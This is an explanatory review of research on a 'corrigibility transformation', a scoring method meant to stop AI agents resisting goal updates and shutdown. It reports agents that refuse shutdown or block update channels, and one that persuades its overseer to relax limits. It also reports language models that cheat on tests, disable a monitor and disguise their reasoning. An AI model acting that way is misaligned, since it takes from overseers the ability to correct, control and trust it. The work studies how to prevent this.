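*Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that designers should define corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, without including successors, and should handle successors through the agent's end goals. For example, they could subtract points if any program at the plant ignores the overseer's instructions. The score would then cover helpers regardless of how the controller got them, but somebody would have to find and test every program.

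### Scoring actions as if the agent refused updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first released in October 2025 and since revised) describes how to turn almost any goal into one that leads an agent to accept updates. The method begins by giving the agent the ability to refuse updates without penalty.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the plant's owners will replace the controller's goal, after which it would produce nothing of value under the old goal. The controller can improve the process for a gain of 14 units, or block the channel that carries updates and then improve the process for a gain of 13. It also chooses whether to accept any update that arrives.

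| Action | Value by the old goal | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the process, refuse updates | 14 | 14 |
| Improve the process, accept updates | 7 | 14.5 |
| Block the channel, refuse updates | 13 | 13 |
| Block the channel, accept updates | 13 | 13.5 |

By the old goal, the best choice is to leave the channel alone and refuse. If the owners banned refusal, the controller would compare 7 with 13 and block the channel. If they rewarded it for each update it received, it might provoke one. The transformation scores every action as if the controller refused updates, then adds a small bonus δ, here 0.5, for accepting them:

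R_C(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)

R_C(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

Q is the total reward the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a and refuses updates. Under this score, the agent gains nothing by blocking the channel, because it can refuse updates without penalty. The bonus doesn't encourage the agent to provoke an update, since it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

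The agent maximises only this immediate score, which it receives after choosing an action and before carrying it out. It can still prepare for the future because Q includes later rewards. But it can't raise the present score by altering its goal or beliefs afterwards. The method resembles MONA, but uses the agent's own prediction in place of the overseer's approval. It also avoids part of the difficulty with cross-world values, because the agent can actually refuse an update and designers can observe what follows.

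### What the theorem covers

Hudson calls a goal "corrigible" if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels were guaranteed, in any set of future states, to leave its goal in place. Theorem 3.1 states that the transformed version of every "basic" goal, meaning one whose rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has, is corrigible.

Its second part concerns performance, and assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever of the two goals motivates it, apart from some chance that a goal persists. Under that assumption, some optimal policy for the transformed goal scores as high on the original goal, up to the first update request, as the original goal's own optimal policy. This is because the agent considers only its immediate score, which is calculated as if the update were refused, so changing what an accepted update would do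 can't change which actions score best. Hudson also proves that the transformed agent will let people interrupt an action partway through.

The result is narrower than a path-specific objective. It removes the agent's motive to avoid changes to its own goal, but not the motive to change the overseer's production limit. Persuading her to relax the limit is worth 17 if the controller refuses updates, which gives persuasion a transformed score of 17.5, compared with 14.5 for improving the process. The controller would accept a new goal whenever she sent one, but would persuade her in the meantime. Designers could lower the score for persuasion to 9.5 by using the path-specific score as the base goal, but Hudson's experiments don't test that combination.

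An extended version covers helpers and successors. The agent can veto updates to every agent it creates, and to every agent those create, so a helper that accepts updates is worth as much in the calculation as one that doesn't. The designers then subtract a penalty for creating any agent that isn't also corrigible. The penalty must exceed the largest possible difference in value between two actions, so that no other advantage of creating such an agent can outweigh it. Theorem 3.6 proves that the resulting goal is corrigible and that this property carries over to the agents created.

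This proof assumes a known list of actions that create disobedient agents. Hudson has no general definition of creating an agent, but suggests that in the short term the list could consist of training neural networks on incorrigible goals. The scheduling program at the plant involves no training, so the list would not include it. According to the companion post, a system that lets one agent veto updates to others would be an engineering challenge.

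### Tests in grids and on language models

In the first experiment, to reach a goal, an agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile sent its shutdown request through a designated channel. The agent could disable each tile by pressing a separate button, and it could refuse the designated request unless the training set-up prevented this. Hudson trained 64 agents with each method. The table gives the results, in per cent of agents, with both tiles active.

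| Training method | Accepted designated shutdown | Refused it | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| Standard | 6 | 78 | 88 |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9 | 75 | 86 |
| Refusal impossible | 0 | 0 | 48 |

Since the tile sent a request only 90% of the time, 89% is close to the highest possible rate. When the designated tile was off, every transformed agent reached the goal. Agents that couldn't refuse often pressed a button instead, as the theory predicts. But those with a large reward for shutting down never learned to keep stepping back onto the tile until it shut them down, although that would have earned them more.

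In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while standard agents accepted about 5%. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted nearly as many where fruit was plentiful (96%), but only 74% where it was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates avoided supervised fruit and went about ten steps before an update, compared with two or three for transformed agents.

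Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming problems that they could solve only by cheating on the tests. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it caught them. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average, but only 1% of the time with a goal statement based on the transformation. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, while the rate of cheating stayed around 90%.

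These numbers are weak evidence about the transformation itself. The new goal statement told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model could follow that instruction without estimating the value of anything. Most of the disguised reasoning also came from one model, Kimi-K2.5. The grid experiments are better evidence because the agents learned from the transformed score, but those agents had only a few ways to avoid an update.

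### Where the guarantee gives out

The transformation gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates when blocking doesn't lower its score. In that case, the plant controller would score 14.5 whether it closed the update channel or left it open. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel lowers the agent's score at least slightly. The controller would also close the channel if doing so freed network capacity that the reactors needed and raised output by 0.3. Its goal would still be corrigible by Hudson's definition, because it would close the channel to increase output. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and suggests combining the method with incentives for conservative behaviour.

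The base goal must also assign no value to its own survival. A count of tonnes meets that requirement. A reward model trained on human ratings might not if the raters preferred agents that stuck to their goals, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

Finally, the agent needs accurate predictions of what follows a refusal. Suppose the controller predicts that the owners will cut the power after one refusal in five. Since an update arrives half the time, a plan to refuse updates has a 0.1 chance of losing everything, and improving the process with the channel open is worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. Blocking the channel is worth 13, so the controller blocks it. It would do the same whenever it predicted a power cut after more than one refusal in seven.

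The companion post suggests conditioning the prediction on the refusal succeeding. It also recommends letting the agent refuse some real updates, so that its predictions stay tied to what happens. The overseer would then sometimes have to send an important correction more than once during training. Rewarding a predictor for accuracy might also lead it to steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. To remove that incentive, Hudson proposes having two predictors compete in a zero-sum contest.

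Adrià, a commenter on the post, questioned whether the method suits current training, because learning the value of refusal requires many steps in an environment where the agent refuses, which seems feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would need fewer steps, and that training a very capable system outside a simulation is difficult with any method.

Adrià also objected to the assumption that agents choose actions for their causal effects, since language models can follow other decision theories. Hudson expects training to select for causal reasoning and would train for it explicitly if it didn't, but doubts that this would be robust. The post lists the reliance on causal decision theory among the work's biggest limitations, along with the lack of a definition of creating an agent.
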